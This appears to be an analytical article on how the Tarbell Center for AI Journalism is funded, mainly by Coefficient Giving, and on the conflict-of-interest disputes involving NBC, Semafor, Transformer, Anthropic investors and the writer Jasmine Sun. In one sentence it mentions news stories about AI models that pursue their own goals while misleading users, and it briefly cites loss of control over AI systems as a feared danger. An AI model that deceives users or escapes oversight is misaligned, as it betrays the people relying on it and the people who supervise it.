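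These rules protect stories but don't guarantee continued funding. Coefficient Giving largely determines how much Tarbell can spend, and Tarbell decides which newsrooms get help hiring reporters to cover AI. The funder can therefore affect how much AI journalism exists, and Tarbell can affect where it appears, without either seeing a story before publication.

A newsroom that has used a grant to hire people will usually want the grant renewed. Its editors might hesitate over a harsh story about Coefficient Giving or a group that Coefficient funds, even if nobody has asked them to. There is no evidence that this has happened at *Machine Gods* or NPR, whose grants are only two months old. It would also be hard to detect, because a story that an editor drops leaves little trace.

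The risk depends on how much of a newsroom's budget the grant covers. NPR is a large broadcaster with many sources of income, and $250,000 pays for only a few journalists. A new show like *Machine Gods* may depend much more on its $480,000. Tarbell also wants to fund new outlets, which would have the least other income.

Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to tell their audiences about its support. This disclosure helps, but a listener who hears that Tarbell helped pay for a programme still won't learn that Coefficient Giving provided nearly nine-tenths of Tarbell's recorded funding. Newsrooms could fix this by also naming Tarbell's main funder, as Transformer does on its standards page.

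Crosson argues that the programme gives newsrooms resources of their own, which they need for strong coverage, and lets Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. An established newsroom with its own editors is better able to resist a funder than a freelancer who needs the next grant. Coefficient Giving is not the only organisation with an interest in AI that pays for journalism projects. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project and a fellowship at the Lenfest Institute, which funds local news.

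Losing its main funder would be much more serious for Tarbell than losing Manifund, whose $28,650 was about 0.1% of its recorded income. Tallinn's latest gift would cover less than 6% of a $14 million budget. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", so a crash in the industry could shrink both fortunes at once.

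Chen defines such a crash as leading AI companies losing, for example, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of a 10% chance from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable in that world. Tarbell would still have to pay salaries and keep its promises to newsrooms.

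More donors would reduce the danger, but Tarbell now has fewer ways to reach small ones. It has stopped using Manifund, and Every.org says it doesn't currently support donations to Tarbell, though Tarbell still accepts them through its own website. Small gifts couldn't change the balance much, because even if Coefficient Giving gave nothing more, other donors would have to contribute another $20.2 million to bring its share of the total down to half.

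## Disputes over funding and coverage, October 2025 to November 2026

Tarbell's funding became a public issue in late 2025, after one of its fellows wrote an NBC News story that involved a Tarbell donor. Over the next year, critics shifted their focus from the donors' views to the donors' investments.

### NBC's story about OpenAI and its critics

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin made this public on 10 October. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California bill on transparency at leading AI companies, and of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case.

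NBC's broader story covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence several of its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell paid the salary of the fellow who wrote the story, and the institute had given Tarbell money. NBC didn't mention this at first. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor (Tani, 2025), reported that NBC quietly added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately.

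The institute's only recorded gift to Tarbell was for reporting grants, not the fellowship, so its money probably didn't pay the NBC fellow. NBC should still have told readers about the connection from the start. A reporter may go easy on an organisation that supports their employer, whichever programme the money is for, and the institute was one of the alleged victims in this story.

OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, and Tani mentions no factual error that the company found. Fortune had already covered Calvin's accusations, so the subject was newsworthy without Tarbell, and the institute's gift isn't needed to explain why NBC ran the story.

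### A review of the fellows' articles

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. It concluded that tech donors were paying to put reporters in newsrooms and that these reporters amplified the donors' concerns. The Examiner gave no counts, didn't explain how it had sorted the articles and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters.

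A list of the fellows' most frequent topics can't show that Tarbell changed the coverage unless it is compared with what other reporters covered. Suppose 30% of the fellows' articles were about safety and regulation. If other AI reporters on the same desks also spent 30% of their articles on those subjects, the fellows would have added stories without changing the mix of topics. If their colleagues' share was only 10%, one explanation could be that Tarbell chose people who were already worried about AI. Another could be that editors gave those stories to the fellows because of their training.

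Several of the newspaper's examples are also a poor match for the concerns of Tarbell's funders, including cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use. When Tarbell appealed for donations on Manifund, it cited AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and mass unemployment as examples of dangers. The closest match in the review is a group of stories about AI models that pursue their own goals while misleading users.

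The review acknowledged some evidence on the other side. The fellow at the South China Morning Post had reported that AI made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient, though an article on how flattering chatbots might harm mental health followed a few days later. The Washington Examiner also noted that negative headlines attract more readers. That gives any newsroom a reason to run gloomy stories about AI, regardless of who pays the reporter.

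Its point about staffing is harder to answer. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs a month later, reportedly for budget reasons. Tarbell's money let NBC add an AI reporter while it was cutting other jobs. That would be true even if nobody at Tarbell influenced a story and every article the fellow wrote was fair.

The newspaper was less convincing about The Argument, a center-left outlet. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million directly in June 2025 for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The outlet later published several pieces critical of AI companies, but the newspaper didn't show that the grant was connected to those pieces.

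### Semafor's report and the replies

In his article of 7 December 2025, Tani described the complaint about NBC as part of a wider fight between people who want faster AI development and people who want more safeguards. He wrote that those who want faster development believed newsrooms were accepting free labour and favouring one side of the debate.

Crosson replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and said it was telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. She described the funder's view, that AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks, as common sense. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell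 fellows.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Semafor that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. None of them would discuss it on the record. Their account is plausible, since an editor who publishes a fellow's mistake is responsible for it, but these newsrooms also benefit from reporters they don't have to pay.

Semafor also hosted a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, but it ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but didn't give a reason, so the early ending isn't evidence that Semafor objected to the funding.

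He thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with trust in the media so low, he wrote, editors might want to think twice about taking journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. He asked an expert on the ethics of nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

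### The funders' shares in Anthropic

By September 2026, the criticism had shifted to funding. In a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) alleged that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. "Allies" could mean people who agree with Anthropic about the risks or people who would get richer if the company did well.

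Tarbell's two largest funders have both invested in Anthropic. When the company announced its first big funding round in 2021, worth $124 million, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Moskovitz reportedly moved his shares, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It isn't clear how much of his stake Tallinn has kept.

If Moskovitz did move the shares, he no longer stands to gain from them personally, but the conflict of interest remains. A higher share price would leave more money for his philanthropy, which provides most of Tarbell's income. Tarbell could therefore benefit indirectly from Anthropic's success, even though Anthropic isn't among its recorded donors.

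Tarbell's journalism could help or hurt Anthropic. Stories about reckless AI companies might help Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful one, and strict rules might hurt its rivals more. But the same stories could make investors and customers nervous about the whole industry. Tarbell told donors that it wanted journalists to hold AI companies to their voluntary safety policies, and Anthropic has one. The fellows' critical scoops about Anthropic are evidence against the idea that Tarbell protects it, although Tani didn't say how many there were. Comparing how often and how harshly the fellows wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI would be a better test.

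### Transformer and Nvidia

In *Jensen Huang should resign*, published in Transformer on 9 November, Hashim (2026) called on the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia to step down. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation three days later (Patience, 2026, *No Leather Jacket Required*). The board reappointed him on 23 November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an article by the US website ZeroHedge.

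The timing is weak evidence of Transformer's influence, since other news organisations had been covering Huang for weeks and Hashim himself suspected that the board would keep Huang. It is also not obvious how the article would have helped an investor in Anthropic, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers.

The article had no note about funding. This complied with Transformer's disclosure rule, because Nvidia isn't a funder and the rule doesn't cover funders' investments. A reader who came straight to the article wouldn't have learned that Transformer's main funder gives away the fortune of an early Anthropic investor.

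Transformer is more open about its opinions. It states on its standards page that it covers AI on the assumption that the technology might soon reshape society and might pose serious risks, and that its editor, Hashim, was head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. An NBC reader, by contrast, has no reason to expect that a nonprofit with a particular interest in AI is paying the reporter.

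### Jasmine Sun's two sources of money

On 17 November 2026, the New York Times announced that it had hired Jasmine Sun, an independent writer on AI and Silicon Valley, to write a weekly newsletter about AI and contribute to its technology editorials. The next day, it published her essay about what Anthropic's employees believe. Anthropic priced its initial public offering that day at $83 a share. According to 凤凰网, the essay didn't mention that Sun had received money from one of Anthropic's shareholders.

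That shareholder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. In January 2026, it named Sun as one of nine reporters in its six-month residency programme, who would have full editorial control of their work (Omidyar Network, 2026). The residency paid $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in total, according to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website. Omidyar Network had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in March 2024. When public trading began, the shares were worth more than $55 million.

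Crosson said that Tarbell's grant to Sun did not fund the Times essay. He said that it had supported a story about data centers in August 2026, and that the story disclosed the grant. He was presumably referring to *No data centers in my backyard*, which Sun published in her own newsletter.

In *No data centers in my backyard*, Sun wrote that AI companies deal with local communities through secrecy agreements and promises of billions of dollars, and compared this to dark money in politics. She also wrote that data centers' water use and air pollution were generally minimal.

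Some critics conflated these connections. In *NYTimes*, an article for the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026) accused the newspaper of failing to disclose "Anthropic funding" behind its new writer. There's no sign that Anthropic paid Sun anything. An Anthropic shareholder paid for her residency. Tarbell paid for a story on a different subject, and Tarbell's main funder gives away the fortune of another Anthropic investor.

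The Times still had a good reason to disclose the residency. Omidyar Network had said that Sun would use it to examine "the communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry", which fairly describes an essay about the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. Sun said in the essay's title that she had spent a year talking to them, so the six-month residency probably overlapped with her research. Omidyar Network replied that its residents have complete editorial autonomy. 凤凰网 reported no direct evidence that any investor had interfered with the essay, and ZeroHedge's article included no reply from the Times.

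The coverage also understated Tarbell's reliance on its main funder. 凤凰网 repeated a Fox News figure of more than $4.7 million from Coefficient Giving, which matches the total of the three grants made by August 2025 but omits two much larger later grants.

### Controlling stories and choosing reporters

In each of these disputes, Tarbell or another funder answered that it doesn't control what journalists write. Nobody has published evidence that Tarbell or its donors assigned a story, read one before publication or asked for a change. But an editorial firewall prevents only that kind of control. Tarbell still chooses which reporters to train, which subjects to favour in its grants and which newsrooms to approach, and those choices can affect what the public reads even if editors control every article.

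The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says it doesn't choose fellows for their ideology. But in its Manifund appeal, it gave journalists' scepticism as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. It said many journalists doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years or pose risks on that scale, mainly because few have engaged deeply with the evidence. An applicant who has studied that evidence and still has doubts would be a good test of the selection policy. Tarbell might admire the applicant's knowledge, or take the doubts as a sign that the applicant hasn't understood the subject. There is no public information on how such applicants fare.

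In the appeal, Tarbell said it wanted reporters to check whether companies keep their safety promises, investigate industry lobbying over AI laws, and recognise early incidents that could be signs of greater danger. They could then report those incidents to decision-makers with "the appropriate level of urgency". Tarbell also wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood the large-scale risks, and coverage at least as urgent as that of climate change.

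NBC's story fits these aims well. The appeal was online by mid-September 2025, a few weeks before a Tarbell fellow wrote the story about OpenAI's legal pressure on its critics. At least one of those critics had been involved in the fight over a California AI bill. A reporter with training in AI policy and a job covering AI companies was likely to find the story even if Tarbell didn't suggest it.

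Tarbell was looking for at least five more partner outlets with the standing of the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Policymakers read these papers, so a single reporter there can have a lot of influence.

Newsrooms limit what Tarbell can achieve because they decide whether to take a fellow, and their editors decide what to publish. By Tarbell's count in 2025, 42% of its full-time alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. That figure excludes fellows who stayed in their newsrooms on Tarbell's money, so it suggests that many editors thought these reporters were worth paying from their own budgets.

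The scoops about Anthropic are good evidence that Tarbell's funders don't control the coverage. They are weaker evidence about how Tarbell selects reporters, because a reporter who worries about advanced AI would have reason to investigate Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A fairer test would be whether Tarbell also supports reporters who think the risks are exaggerated.

Outside money is common in journalism. Foundations have given nonprofit news organisations $11 billion worldwide since 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Some newsroom funding now comes from the AI industry. In September 2026, OpenAI promised another $10 million for the Lenfest Institute's newsroom fellowships, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). A month later, Tarbell pledged at least $10 million to newsrooms.

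The Lenfest fellows are engineers who build AI tools for 11 American news organisations, so OpenAI isn't choosing who reports on it, but it is helping to choose which newsrooms can afford to experiment with AI. Those newsrooms may come to rely on its credits. The Philadelphia Inquirer has used the programme to build a chatbot that searches its archives, and its technology chief told Nieman Lab that he would much rather use the credits than pay for such work himself. Readers of an Inquirer story about OpenAI have as much reason to want a disclosure as readers of an NBC story about the company.
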